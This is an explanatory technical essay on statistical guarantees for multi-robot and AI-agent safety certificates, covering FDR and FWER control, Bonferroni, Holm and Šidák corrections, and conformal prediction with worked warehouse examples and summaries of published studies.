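Suppose a company tests a large fleet and certifies 100 robots with an FDR of 10%. About ten of the 100 may be unsafe. A procedure that certified exactly ten unsafe robots every time would meet the target, but the claim "all 100 are safe" would always be false. Another procedure with the same FDR might certify 100 safe robots 90% of the time and 100 unsafe robots the other 10%. From the FDR alone, the company can conclude only that the chance of the whole list being safe is at most 90%.

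The guarantee doesn't carry over to part of the list either. If ten of the 100 robots are unsafe and the warehouse picks four at random, there is a 35% chance that at least one of the four is unsafe. If it picks the four fastest, the chance could be much higher, because robots that keep too little distance may also finish their work sooner.

Even "most of the robots on this list are safe" is a stronger claim than the FDR supports, because the FDR is an average over many lists. To make the claim about one list, Hemerik recommends controlling the *false discovery exceedance*, the probability that the share of false positives is above a chosen limit. His example uses 4,088 genes that might affect how much vitamin B2 a bacterium produces. A method that controls the exceedance selected 103 genes, with 95% confidence that at most ten were false positives. Bonferroni's method, which controls the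 FWER, selected 53.

The FDR makes more sense when mistakes have minor consequences and someone will check the results, for example when engineers are choosing which of many candidate policies to test further.

### Alarms and test suites

A monitor that raises an alarm if any of its tests finds a problem has 800 chances per run to raise a false one, so it needs a correction for multiple tests. The engineers might limit the probability of any false alarm in a safe run to 5%. But the probability that an alarm is justified also depends on how common hazards are. Suppose one run in 100 has a real hazard and the monitor catches 90% of those. In 10,000 runs, 90 would have a justified alarm and 495 would have a false one, so only about 15% of the runs with an alarm would have a hazard. To raise that share to 90%, the engineers would have to limit false alarms to about 0.1% of safe runs.

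If an alarm only prompts someone to investigate, correcting for multiple tests may do more harm than good. EMEA calls such a correction "counterproductive" when companies run many tests only to flag possible risks of a drug, since any flag still needs a medical judgement. The same would apply to a warehouse monitor whose alarms only add a line to a log. If its alarms stop all work on the floor, the engineers have more reason to limit false alarms.

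Some software has to issue certificates and alarms from the same tests. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a tool that checks whether an agent built on a language model still works after an update. The agent attempts each test scenario many times, and the verdict is "pass", "fail" or "inconclusive". For instance, if the agent must succeed at least 85% of the time and succeeds in 90% of its attempts, the verdict is inconclusive after 50 or 100 attempts and a pass after 200. A suite of scenarios fails if any scenario fails, passes if every scenario passes, and is otherwise inconclusive.

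Each added scenario is another chance for the suite to fail wrongly, so Bhardwaj applies the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which makes the separate tests stricter as the number of scenarios grows. Passing the suite is a joint claim about all the scenarios and needs no correction. Bhardwaj shows that an agent below the threshold passes a single scenario with probability at most α, and by Berger's argument the same limit holds for the suite.

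The correction can even make false passes more likely when AgentAssay compares a new version of an agent with the old one. The null hypothesis is that the new version is no worse. A scenario passes if the test finds no significant drop and had enough power to find one, so the limit on false passes is β, the probability of missing a real drop. Suppose the engineers choose a sample size that gives α = 0.05 and β = 0.10. With 50 scenarios, the correction lowers the significance level for the smallest p-value to 0.001. At the same sample size, the test would miss a drop of the size they planned for about 57% of the time instead of 10%. The engineers would have to recalculate the power at the stricter level and probably run more trials.

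### Matching the error to the claim

The table gives the error to control for each claim and what it means for the separate tests, starting from a level of 0.05.

| Claim | Error to control | Level for each test |
|---|---|---|
| All robots are safe at every step | Probability of a false joint certificate | 0.05, if every test must pass |
| Every robot on this list is safe at every step | FWER | Stricter, to allow for the number of robots |
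| Every agent-step on this list is safe | FWER | Much stricter, to allow for all 800 tests |
| At least 90% of this list is safe, with 95% confidence | False discovery exceedance | Usually less strict than for the FWER |
| Lists like this one are at least 90% safe on average | FDR of 10% | Depends on how many tests give strong results |
| A safe run rarely sets off an alarm | Probability of any false alarm per run | Stricter, to allow for all the tests in a run |
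| An alarm usually means trouble | Share of alarms that are false | Depends on how common hazards are |
| An alarm is a reason to take a look | Number of false alarms that staff can handle | Often no correction |

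## Replacing many tests with one score per run

When the claim is about a whole run, the engineers may not need 800 tests. They can score each run by its worst value over all robots and steps and set a limit on that score. If the worst value is within the limit, the other 799 are too, so the engineers need only one test and no correction for multiple testing.

Suppose each robot plans its route around forecasts of where the other robots will be. Because the forecasts are inexact, the engineers want to draw a circle around each forecast position and claim that, in 95% of runs, all four robots stay inside their circles at all 200 steps. If they chose the 800 radii separately, each circle could fail in a different run, so the share of runs with at least one failure could be much higher than the failure rate of any single circle.

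### Split conformal prediction, step by step

*Split conformal prediction* sets the radius from past runs:

1. Collect n runs that played no part in training the forecasting software. These are the *calibration set*.
2. Score each run by its largest forecast error over all robots and steps.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call this score C.
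4. In the next run, draw a circle of radius C around every forecast position.

The guarantee is that

P(score of the next run ≤ C) ≥ 1 − α.

With 19 calibration runs and α = 0.05, the rank is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so C is the largest of the 19 scores. If nothing sets the next run apart from these, it is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks, so the chance that it has the largest score is 1 in 20. By the same argument, for any n, the new run is within C with probability at least k/(n + 1). With 18 runs, the rank rounds up to 19, but there is no 19th score and the radius would have to be infinite. A finite radius therefore needs at least 19 runs.

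The argument requires the runs to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the 20 runs is equally likely. Independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable. Steps within a run generally aren't, because a robot's position at step 58 depends on its position at step 57, so the whole run gets one score. The robots and steps within a run can depend on each other in any way. The argument still holds if the forecasts are bad, but C will be large.

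To apply the same method to the half-metre rule, the engineers can score each run by the smallest distance between a robot and anything else. The smallest distance across 19 runs is then a 95% lower limit on the smallest distance in the next run. This takes far fewer runs than the 2,995 used to certify robot 3 at one step, but the claim is weaker because it allows a failure in 5% of runs. A limit that holds in 99.9% of runs requires at least 999 runs.

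### Comparison with a union bound

In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) plan routes for robots and self-driving cars among pedestrians. They calibrate a separate radius for each future step. To make all T radii hold simultaneously with probability 1 − α, they apply the union bound and give each step an error level of α/T.

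The planner then keeps the car at least half a metre plus that step's radius from each forecast position. If a pedestrian is within that radius of their forecast position, the car is at least half a metre from them. The whole route is therefore safe with probability at least 1 − α, provided that the car's movements don't change what the pedestrians do.

A smaller error level needs more calibration runs, because with n runs the required rank exists only if n + 1 is at least 1 divided by the error level. Lindemann and colleagues suggest taking the largest error across all agents at each step, which in the warehouse reduces the number of radii from 800 to 200. The engineers could also take each robot's largest error across all steps.

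| What gets its own radius | Error level for each | Fewest calibration runs |
|---|---|---|
| Each robot at each step | 0.05/800 | 15,999 |
| Each step, using the worst robot | 0.05/200 | 3,999 |
| Each robot, using its worst step | 0.05/4 | 79 |
| The whole run | 0.05 | 19 |

With 15,999 runs, the union bound over 800 tests sets each radius to the largest error observed for that robot at that step. Using one score per run instead sets the threshold at the 15,200th smallest score, so up to 799 runs can have larger scores.

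The single score narrows the circles more when large errors occur in the same runs. If the 800 errors were independent, each could have an error level of 0.0000641, barely more than the union bound's 0.0000625, so the single score would require fewer calibration runs but hardly narrow the circles. If a person crossing the floor spoils many forecasts at once, most of the large errors fall in a few bad runs, and the circles can be narrower.

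*PASC* (Kotte, 2026) compared the single score with the union bound on software that works in three stages: finding names in text, linking each name to a database entry, and deciding what type of thing it refers to. The target was for all three stages to be right on at least 90% of sentences, where a stage is right if the set of answers it returns includes the correct one. The single score achieved 96.4% and the union bound 93.4%, with the same average number of answers per set.

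These results are hard to interpret. With 1,000 calibration sentences and no tied scores, the single-score method should cover just over 90% on average, so 96.4% is higher than expected. When Kotte lowered the target to 80%, the method covered only 76.6%, while the union bound covered 88.7%. Tied scores could explain the 96.4% but not the 76.6%, which may be due to chance or a difference between the calibration and test sentences.

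### When the noisiest step sets the width

A plain maximum gives every step the same radius. If the warehouse forecasts are off by a few centimetres one step ahead and by a metre 200 steps ahead, the last steps nearly always determine the score. If C were 1.5 metres, for example, the robots would have to keep two metres from each other's forecast positions even at the next step, and might be unable to move.

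A single radius is reasonable when errors are about the same size throughout the run. In *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, Jahanshahi and Chen (2026) study a system that can't observe its full state and has to estimate it. They score each run by the plain maximum of the estimation errors at a series of sampling times. This score doesn't cover the times between samples, so they add a limit on how fast the error can grow. If it can grow by at most half a metre per second and samples are a tenth of a second apart, the radius has to increase by five centimetres before the next sample.

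For errors that do change in size, Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, multiply each step's error Rₜ by a weight wₜ before taking the maximum:

R = max(w₁R₁, w₂R₂, …, w_T R_T).

Calibrating R as before gives C. If R is at most C, then every wₜRₜ is at most C, so the error at step t is at most C/wₜ, and steps with smaller weights get wider circles.

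Suppose a run has two steps, with typical errors of 0.1 and 1 metre. Weights of 10/11 and 1/11 make the two weighted errors equal. If calibration gives C = 0.2 metres, the radii are 0.22 and 2.2 metres. With a plain maximum, the radius would be about 2.2 metres at both steps.

Cleaveland and colleagues use one set of runs to choose the weights that minimise the value R stays below in 95% of those runs. The weights must be nonnegative and add up to 1, since otherwise the optimiser could set them all to zero. The exact formulation has a yes-or-no variable for each step of each run, recording whether that step has the largest weighted error. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that replacing these variables with the requirement that R be no smaller than any weighted error leaves the optimal value unchanged, because the optimiser already pushes R down as far as it can.

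They then calibrate C on a second set of runs. The optimiser chose the weights to make the first set's scores small, so a new run's score would not be exchangeable with them. Poor weights make the circles wider than necessary but don't affect the guarantee, so the warehouse engineers could fit the weights from a modest number of runs and still rely on it.

### Pedestrians and fighter jets

Cleaveland and colleagues compared their method with the union bound on two simulated forecasting tasks at α = 0.05. One task was to forecast where pedestrians walk in the ORCA simulator, and the other was to forecast the altitude of an F16 fighter jet as it pulls up to avoid the ground. They repeated each experiment with 100 random splits of the data. Coverage in the table is the average share of new runs in which every step was within its limit.

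| | Pedestrians (ORCA) | F16 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast steps, over 2.5 seconds | 20 | 25 |
| Runs for fitting weights | 50 | 100, 200 or 400 |
| Runs for calibrating C | 596 | 900, 800 or 600 |
| Coverage with weighted maximum | 95.58% | 95.3% |
| Coverage with union bound | 99.45% | 99.3% |

The union bound exceeded the 95% target by four points because its regions were wider than necessary. The weighted maximum gave smaller regions in both studies, with a larger improvement for the pedestrians.

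Cleaveland and colleagues attribute the difference to the pedestrian errors' longer tails, in which very large errors were more common relative to ordinary ones. With 20 steps, the union bound needs a radius that holds 99.75% of the time at each step, while any method needs at least the radius that holds 95% of the time. The union bound's radius is therefore at most 1.5 times as large as necessary if errors follow a bell curve, and at most 4.5 times if the chance of an error larger than x falls only as 1/x². With the warehouse's 800 tests, these limits would be 2 and 28 times.

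The coverage figures also show that the pedestrian errors often overlapped. With about 600 calibration runs, each of the union bound's 20 radii should fail in about 0.16% of runs. If no two ever failed in the same run, about 3% of runs would have a failure, but only 0.55% did.

Using more runs to fit the weights leaves fewer to calibrate C. In the F16 study, increasing the number of fitting runs from 100 to 400 made the regions slightly smaller, but coverage varied more across splits, with its standard deviation rising from 0.77 to 0.95 percentage points.

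### Many later runs from one calibration set

The engineers would normally calculate C once and then use it for thousands of runs. However, the 95% guarantee is an average over calibration sets as well as over new runs. If the calibration runs happened to have unusually low scores, C will be too small, and the engineers will use that same value for every later run.

Once C is fixed, the true coverage may be above or below 95%. Cleaveland and colleagues note that the coverage follows a beta distribution across calibration sets, centred near 95%, with a spread that shrinks as the set grows. With 19 calibration runs, the chance that the true coverage is below 90% is 0.9¹⁹, or about 13.5%. With 999 runs, the standard deviation is 0.7 percentage points.

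Later runs that share a calibration set are therefore not independent, even if the robots start afresh each time. If one run fails, C is more likely to be too small, so the next run is also more likely to fail. With 19 calibration runs, the first new run fails with probability 5%. If it does, the second fails with probability 2/21, or about 9.5%.

The joint guarantee for m new runs follows from the same ranking argument. C is the largest of the 19 calibration scores, so all the new runs are within C exactly when the largest of all 19 + m scores belongs to a calibration run. This happens with probability 19/(19 + m).

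| New runs | Chance that all are within C | Chance if they were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 90.5% | 90.3% |
| 10 | 65.5% | 59.9% |
| 100 | 16.0% | 0.6% |

On average, five runs in 100 fail whether or not they share a calibration set, but the failures cluster when the runs share one. The engineers need 190 calibration runs for a 95% guarantee over a whole shift of ten runs, compared with 199 using a union bound. They could also score each shift by its worst run. This takes 19 past shifts, which is also 190 runs, and the guarantee still holds if runs in the same shift affect each other.

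Alternatively, they can ask for 95% confidence that the particular C they calculated covers at least 95% of future runs. If C is the largest calibration score, this takes 59 runs, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. The calculation is the same as for robot 3's 2,995 clean runs, with a permitted failure rate of 0.05 instead of 0.001.

### Tolerating a set number of failures

A run's score can be lower than its maximum error if some robots are allowed to fail. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, let the user choose how many robots may exceed their limit during a mission. Each robot's score is its largest error during the mission. If one of five robots may fail, the mission's score is the fourth smallest of the five scores, since any limit on that score holds for at least four robots. In the warehouse, allowing one failure would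 mean using the third smallest of the four scores.

The sample size is the number of missions, because robots on the same mission affect each other. With five robots per mission, 300 missions provide 300 data points, not 1,500. Cherenson and Panagou choose the rank so that the guarantee holds for the calibration set they have. For 90% coverage with 90% confidence, they use the 278th smallest of 300 scores, while ordinary split conformal prediction would use the 271st.

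Three simulations tested the method with a coverage target of 90%. In the first, three light and three heavy drones carried a load together, and the score measured the difference between each drone's intended and actual force. No drone was allowed to fail. After five rounds of 500 missions, the limits held in 99.9% of missions for the light drones and 96.1% for the heavy ones. Coverage also stayed above 90% in the other two simulations. In one, teams moved in formation around obstacles, and one of three ground robots was allowed to fail. In the other, teams tracked a moving target, and one of five robots of each type was allowed to fail.

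Calibrating each robot separately gave worse coverage, which fell below 90% for the drones in the formation study after the fifth round and briefly for the ground robots in the tracking study. But the separate calibration also ignored how one robot's new safety margin changes the others' movements, so the mission score may not explain the whole difference in coverage.

Ground robots and drones have separate limits in this method. A guarantee that covers both types at once needs a union bound over the two, with half the permitted error for each. A union bound over every robot and timestep would split the permitted error into far smaller shares.

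The robot that is allowed to fail can differ from mission to mission. If a team of five is allowed one failure, 90% coverage of missions guarantees only 0.9 × 4/5 = 72% coverage for a robot picked at random. It guarantees nothing for a particular robot, since the same one might fail on every mission. Allowing a failure is therefore suitable for tracking a target, where four good estimates may be enough, but not for keeping robots away from people.

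### Driving sessions as the unit

A self-driving car plans its path many times during a drive, and its errors at neighbouring moments are related because the traffic is the same. The unit of calibration has to be large enough to contain these related errors, so *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (Chang and Ahmed, 2026) gives one score to each driving session.

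Their software generates 15 candidate paths for the next four seconds, predicts each path's clearance from other road users, and selects one. The error at that moment is the predicted clearance minus the real clearance, and the session's score is its largest error. The certified clearance for a new path is the predicted clearance minus C.

A path can look best because the software has overestimated its clearance. Chang and Ahmed calibrate C using the errors of the selected paths, so it already allows for this. To certify all 15 candidates, they would have to include the errors of all 15 in the maximum.

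The experiments used 300 recorded sessions from Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, half for calibration and half for testing, with a permitted error of 10%. One version of the software predicted a single future for the surrounding traffic. Its C was 1.43 metres, and 68.7% of the selected paths had a certified clearance of at least zero. Another version sampled many futures and used the average clearance in the worst tenth of them. Its C was 0.03 metres, and 87.3% of paths met that threshold. C is lower partly because the predictions are more cautious, so the share of paths that meet the threshold is the better comparison. The real clearance was at least the certified amount in 93.3% of test sessions for the single-future version and 96.7% for the other.

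Both versions have the same statistical guarantee, but a better prediction makes the certificate more useful. The study used only one planning moment per session, so it didn't test whether the maximum over a long session would still leave enough certified clearance to be useful.

As with a list of safe robots, the 10% limit applies to the chance of issuing a false certificate, not to the share of certificates that are false. If only 20% of paths got certificates, half of those certificates could be false. In the tests, at most about 2% of sessions had a false certificate.

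### Agents built from separate modules

Engineers need every score from the same runs to take a maximum. A company that builds an agent from several suppliers' language models may get only a pass or fail from each stage. Li studied this situation using the two-stage intrusion detector whose errors were correlated. Each stage had an error level of 5%, so the union bound limited the chance of any error to 10%.

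If the company can test both stages on the same inputs, it can count the runs in which either stage fails and calculate an upper confidence bound on the failure rate. Each run again gets one score, either pass or fail. Over 12 combinations of model and data set, Li obtained an average bound of 8.6% from audits of 3,500 or 1,376 runs. Earlier audits of 397 or 109 runs gave 12.4%, which is worse than the union bound.

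The audit result applies to the one system the company will deploy. The union bound's 10% is an average over calibration sets, so a particular system can exceed it. Li recalibrated each combination five times, producing 60 systems, and could certify 38 of them below 10%.

Sometimes the company knows only how often each stage fails and how often two stages fail together. For two stages with failure rates p₁ and p₂ and a joint failure rate q, the chance of any failure is

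p₁ + p₂ − q.

If each stage fails on 5% of inputs (p₁ and p₂) and both fail on 1.7% (q), at least one fails on 8.3%. But the company has to estimate all three rates, using upper bounds for p₁ and p₂ and a lower bound for q, so the uncertainty in each estimate raises the certified failure rate. Li's average certificate by this method was 9.9%, hardly better than the union bound. Joint failures can also be too rare to measure. If q is 0.1%, it takes about 3,000 audited runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

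With three or more stages, subtracting the joint failure rate of every pair can underestimate the overall failure rate. Suppose three stages all fail on the same 5% of inputs. Their rates sum to 15%, and subtracting 5% for each of the three pairs leaves zero, although the true rate is 5%. Li proves that it is safe to subtract the joint rates of pairs that link all the stages without forming a loop. For three stages that means two pairs, which gives the correct 5% here. The experiments covered only two stages. When the raw scores from every stage are available, Li recommends calibrating their maximum, as Kotte does.

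### What a single score can't show

A single score can't identify which robot failed. If robot 3's forecasts are much worse than the others', its errors determine C and all four robots get wide circles. The engineers can check the logs to see which robot had the largest errors, but the calibration doesn't limit the chance that they blame the wrong one.

A monitor can use C as an alarm threshold, stopping the run as soon as any error exceeds it. At most 5% of normal runs would then have a false alarm, on average over calibration sets. This holds only for runs of up to 200 steps, because a longer run has more chances to produce a large error.

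The failures may also be concentrated in the hardest runs. Kotte divided the test sentences into five groups by how uncertain the software was about the names in them. The single score covered every sentence in the four easier groups but only 82% of those in the hardest. A warehouse certificate that holds in 95% of runs could similarly fail in a quarter of runs during the busiest fifth of the day.

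If the engineers want to know about individual robots, they can calibrate a separate radius for each one, at an error level of 0.05/4. Robot 3's bad forecasts would then widen only robot 3's circles.

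## Dividing the error budget: Bonferroni, Holm and unequal shares

Engineers who calibrate a separate radius for each of four robots at an error level of 0.05/4 are using the *Bonferroni correction*. They divide their error budget, the total error of 0.05 that they will accept, among the tests. This controls the FWER, so it suits a list of certificates that people may rely on one at a time. The correction is unnecessary when the only claim is that every test passed.

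### Equal shares

For m tests and a total budget of α, the procedure has two steps:

1. Compute a p-value for each test.
2. Issue a certificate wherever the p-value is at most α/m.

The proof uses the union bound. Suppose m₀ of the m agent-steps are unsafe. Each unsafe one passes with probability at most α/m, so the chance that any of them passes is at most m₀α/m, which is no more than α. This holds however the tests depend on each other. For 800 tests and α = 0.05, the threshold α/m is 0.0000625.

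The *Šidák correction* instead uses the threshold 1 − (1 − α)^(1/m), which is about 0.0000641 for 800 tests. This threshold comes from inverting the growth formula for independent tests. If each test avoids a false positive with probability (1 − α)^(1/m), then m independent tests all avoid one with probability 1 − α.

Some kinds of positive dependence are also allowed. Slepian's inequality, which Dey and Bhandari (2021) use in *FWER Goes to Zero for Correlated Normal*, covers one-sided tests whose test statistics are jointly normal. Raising the correlations between these statistics can't lower the chance that every statistic stays below its threshold, so if no correlation is negative, the FWER is no higher than for independent tests.

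Šidák's threshold is slightly too loose when errors coincide less often than they would if they were independent. Even if no two errors ever coincided, 800 tests would have an FWER of 5.13%, compared with the 5% target. But certifying an agent-step takes 9,651 clean runs with Šidák's threshold and 9,676 with Bonferroni's, so saving 25 runs gives little reason to make an extra assumption about how errors are related.

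### Holm's procedure

Bonferroni's threshold allows for the possibility that all m null hypotheses are true. Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, showed that the threshold can be relaxed after each rejection:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m. If it is at or below this threshold, issue the certificate and go on to the next p-value.
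3. Compare the second with α/(m − 1), the third with α/(m − 2), and so on. The last threshold is α.
4. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold, and issue no certificate for that test or any after it.

To see why this works, suppose again that m₀ agent-steps are unsafe. By the union bound, all their p-values exceed α/m₀ with probability at least 1 − α. In that case, when the procedure reaches the first unsafe agent-step, all m₀ are still on the list, so the threshold is at most α/m₀. The p-value is above this threshold, so the procedure stops without issuing a false certificate. Like Bonferroni's proof, this one allows any dependence between the tests.

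Suppose the engineers want a list of safe robots and have planned 6,370 runs. A robot must be safe at all 200 steps, so its overall p-value is the largest of its 200 per-step p-values, which comes from the step with the most violations. The table shows the three corrections for α = 0.05.

| Robot | Most violations at any step | p-value | Bonferroni (0.0125) | Šidák (0.0127) | Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
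| 1 | 0 | 0.0017 | Pass | Pass | Pass (0.0125) |
| 2 | 1 | 0.0126 | Fail | Pass | Pass (0.0167) |
| 4 | 1 | 0.0126 | Fail | Pass | Pass (0.025) |
| 3 | 2 | 0.0473 | Fail | Fail | Pass (0.05) |

The number of runs is chosen so that Šidák and Bonferroni give different results. With 6,300 runs and the same violations, both methods would pass only robot 1, while Holm would still pass all four.

Holm's thresholds are never below α/m, so his procedure certifies everything that Bonferroni's does and sometimes more. The gain is largest when many of the null hypotheses are clearly false. In Holm's example, four of ten effects are absent, four are very large and two are moderate. The chance of detecting both moderate effects is 0.439 with Bonferroni and 0.565 with Holm.

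With 800 agent-steps, Holm's first threshold is still 0.0000625, so the engineers need 9,676 clean runs to issue any certificate. An agent-step with one violation in 9,676 runs has a p-value of about 0.00067, which is too large to certify under Bonferroni, but Holm's procedure can certify up to 74 such agent-steps if the other 726 have no violations.

Holm points out that his procedure can't produce narrower confidence intervals than Bonferroni's, so it doesn't help engineers who want to publish a safety margin for every agent-step.

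### Unequal shares

The shares don't have to be equal. If test k has error level αₖ, the union bound limits the FWER to the sum of the αₖ, so any split that adds up to 0.05 is valid.

Suppose robot 3 can only be tested on a real floor, while the others can be tested in simulation. The engineers could give robot 3 a share of 0.03 and divide the remaining 0.02 equally among the other three. Robot 3 would then need 3,505 clean runs instead of 4,380, and each of the others would need 5,009. However, robot 3 would have up to a 3% chance of a false certificate. If it is also the heaviest robot, the engineers may prefer to give it a smaller share and test it for longer.

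They have to fix the shares before they see the results. If they waited and gave the whole budget to whichever robot had the lowest p-value, they would in effect be testing all four at 0.05. With four independent robots exactly at the permitted limit, the chance of a false certificate would be 18.5%.

Holm's procedure also works with unequal shares. The engineers give each test a weight, divide each p-value by its weight and sort the results. They compare each result with α divided by the total weight of the tests that have not yet passed. When a test passes, its share of α goes to the remaining tests in proportion to their weights.

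Unequal shares are useful for planning routes, because forecasts of where other robots or people will be get worse with time. If a robot is safe at step t with probability at least cₜ, the whole route is safe with probability at least

1 − Σ(1 − cₜ).

Liang, Luo and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction*. One of their planners requires high confidence for the next few steps and gradually less for later ones. In the warehouse, the engineers could allow an error of 0.0001 at each of the first 100 steps and 0.0004 at each of the last 100, for a total of 0.05. Compared with equal shares of 0.00025, this makes the circles wider around near forecasts and narrower around distant ones, where a wide circle is most likely to block the route.

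Liang and colleagues also have a planner that searches a grid and sets its confidence levels as it goes. For each grid point, it measures the distance to the nearest forecast obstacle position. The confidence level for that point is the share of calibration runs with a forecast error no larger than this distance. Because the planner chooses both the route and the shares using the calibration data, the condition on cₜ may no longer hold. With 19 calibration runs, a point whose distance is just greater than the largest error would count as 100% safe and use none of the budget, yet the next run has a 1 in 20 chance of a larger error. The engineers could avoid this problem by testing the finished route on a second set of runs.

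### Correcting for agents but not for steps

A correction covers only the tests included in its count. In *Multi-Agent Reachability Calibration with Conformal Prediction*, Muthali, Shen and colleagues (2023) forecast a region that each nearby road user should stay within, so that a self-driving car can plan around it. They consider the three nearest road users and allow a total error of 0.05, so Šidák's formula gives each one a level of 0.01695.

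Their proof assumes that road users act independently, given everything that has happened so far. But the forecasts extend three seconds ahead, which is long enough for drivers to react to each other. Bonferroni doesn't need this assumption, and its level would be 0.01667, which is only slightly stricter.

The 0.05 applies separately to each of six forecast times, half a second apart. On recordings from the nuScenes data set, all three road users were inside their regions 96.2% to 98.5% of the time, depending on how far ahead the forecast was. Each figure meets the target, but the six miss rates add up to 16.5%, so the union bound shows only that all six forecasts hold together at least 83.5% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, since a driver who leaves the region at one moment is often still outside it half a second later. To guarantee 95% for all three road users at all six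 times, Bonferroni would set each level at 0.05/18, or about 0.0028.

Dividing the budget also can't correct a test whose error rate exceeds its share. Muthali and colleagues applied the same correction to an earlier method that doesn't calibrate its forecasts against past errors. The method's coverage on the nuScenes recordings fell to 81.6% at one of the six times.

### What the correction costs

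Each clean run multiplies the p-value for robot 3 at step 57 by 0.999, so the p-value shrinks exponentially as the runs add up. A threshold 800 times stricter therefore takes far fewer than 800 times as many runs. To certify a violation probability below 0.001 with no violations, the engineers need about

n = ln(m/α)/0.001 = (ln(1/α) + ln m)/0.001

runs per test. The cost grows with the logarithm of the number of tests, and doubling m adds only 693 runs.

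The table also shows how much testing many times reduces a certified radius, the size of disturbance that can't change an agent's action. Suppose the engineers add random noise to robot 3's observation 10,000 times and it chooses the same action every time. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a common formula sets the radius at zσ, where z is the value a standard bell curve exceeds with probability equal to the upper bound on how often the noise changes the action. That bound is about 0.0003 for a single test and 0.00097 for one of 800 tests.

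| Tests | Level for each | Clean runs for each | Radius from 10,000 agreeing samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 2,995 | 3.43σ |
| 4 | 0.0125 | 4,380 | 3.33σ |
| 800 | 0.0000625 | 9,676 | 3.10σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000005 | 16,803 | 2.93σ |

With 800 tests, the radius is about 10% smaller than with one. About 32,300 samples per test would restore it.

If each of the 800 tests had its own runs, the correction would raise the total from 2.4 million runs to 7.7 million. Most of that total comes from giving each test separate data, and the correction accounts for a factor of only 3.2. If all the tests share the same runs, the total rises from 2,995 to 9,676.

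The correction also reduces power. A robot with a true violation probability of 0.0001 at step 57 has a 74% chance of completing 2,995 clean runs but only a 38% chance of completing 9,676. As before, the engineers can plan a longer test that allows some violations. If they allow up to three in about 16,500 runs, the test meets Bonferroni's threshold and this robot passes 91% of the time. A single uncorrected test achieved about the same power with 4,740 runs and at most one violation.

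### Agents with their own goals

Sampling certificates for several agents can use the same division. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, train agents that each have a goal for the whole run, such as reaching a target without ever colliding, and a required probability of achieving it. They then fix the agents' strategies, carry out fresh runs and calculate a confidence interval for each agent's success rate. To make all m intervals correct together with probability 1 − δ, they divide δ among the agents beforehand, equally or unequally. With equal shares and n runs, each interval extends

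√(ln(2m/δ)/(2n))

on either side of the observed rate. With 1,000 runs and δ = 0.05, that is 0.043 for one agent, 0.049 for three and 0.072 for 800. The agents can share the same runs.

Dividing the error budget is necessary to publish separate intervals or to certify some agents when others fail, but not to make a single claim that every agent meets its requirement.

Adalat and colleagues' main results table shows uncorrected 95% intervals for one selected agent in each of eight games. In seven games, the lower end is above the required probability, and widening the intervals to cover all eight games at once would not change this. But the published endpoints are averages over five separately trained teams, so they don't certify any particular team.

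### Searching for the worst case

Researchers in *statistical model checking*, which uses simulation to estimate how likely a system is to satisfy a property, were correcting for many tests more than a decade ago. *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (D'Argenio, Legay and colleagues, 2014) considers a computer virus that can choose which machine to attack next. Its chance of reaching a given machine depends on those choices. A *scheduler* is a rule that settles every choice, and there are usually far too many schedulers to test them all.

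D'Argenio and colleagues pick M schedulers at random and test whether any of them makes the probability exceed a threshold. One positive result is enough to support the claim, so the chance of a false positive grows with M. They correct for this with Šidák's formula, which assumes the tests are independent. The assumption holds because each scheduler has its own independent simulations. An earlier algorithm repeated the test on new candidates until one succeeded, without any correction, and they warn that such an algorithm will eventually give a wrong answer.

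After each simulation, the sequential test updates a ratio that measures how much better one hypothesis fits the data than the other, and it stops when the ratio crosses an upper or lower limit. With both error levels at 0.05, the upper limit is 19 for one scheduler and about 15,600 for 800. The logarithm of the ratio changes by a roughly steady amount per simulation, so the number of simulations needed again grows with ln M.

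The same is true when they estimate probabilities instead. An estimate within 0.01 of the truth, with 99% confidence, takes 26,492 simulations for one scheduler and 54,986 per scheduler when there are 300. All 300 together need about 16.5 million, so D'Argenio and colleagues run fewer simulations by dropping the worse half of the candidates after each round. Their guarantee covers only the schedulers in the sample, and one they never picked may be more dangerous than any of these.

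### Is Bonferroni too conservative?

Bonferroni's correction is barely stricter than necessary when the tests are independent and all their null hypotheses are true. For 800 tests, each run at a threshold of 0.05/800 = 0.0000625, the FWER is 1 − (1 − 0.0000625)⁸⁰⁰, or 4.88%, just under the 5% limit.

If only 40 of the 800 agent-steps are unsafe, the FWER is at most 0.25%, well below the target. But the engineers don't know how many are unsafe, so they can't divide the budget by 40. Holm's procedure uses some of the unused budget by relaxing the threshold as more agent-steps are certified.

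The complaint is more justified when the tests are strongly dependent. Dey and Bhandari model each test result as the sum of a part that all the tests share and a part of its own, both following bell curves. They prove that for any fixed positive correlation, Bonferroni's FWER falls towards zero as the number of tests grows. In their simulation of 10,000 tests with a correlation of 0.5, the FWER was about 0.8%. This estimate is rough because they drew the separate parts only once and reused them. The proof depends on the bell curve. *Asymptotics in Multiple Hypotheses Testing under Dependence* (2024) gives examples of other distributions for which the FWER stays above zero however many tests there are.

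Using most of the unused error would save the engineers few runs unless the correlation is very high. The table applies the bell-curve model to 800 tests. Its third column gives the per-test significance level at which the FWER would be 5%.

| Correlation | FWER with Bonferroni | Level that would be enough | Clean runs at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 0.000064 | 9,651 |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | About 0.00024 | About 8,300 |
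| 0.9 | 0.15% | About 0.005 | About 5,300 |

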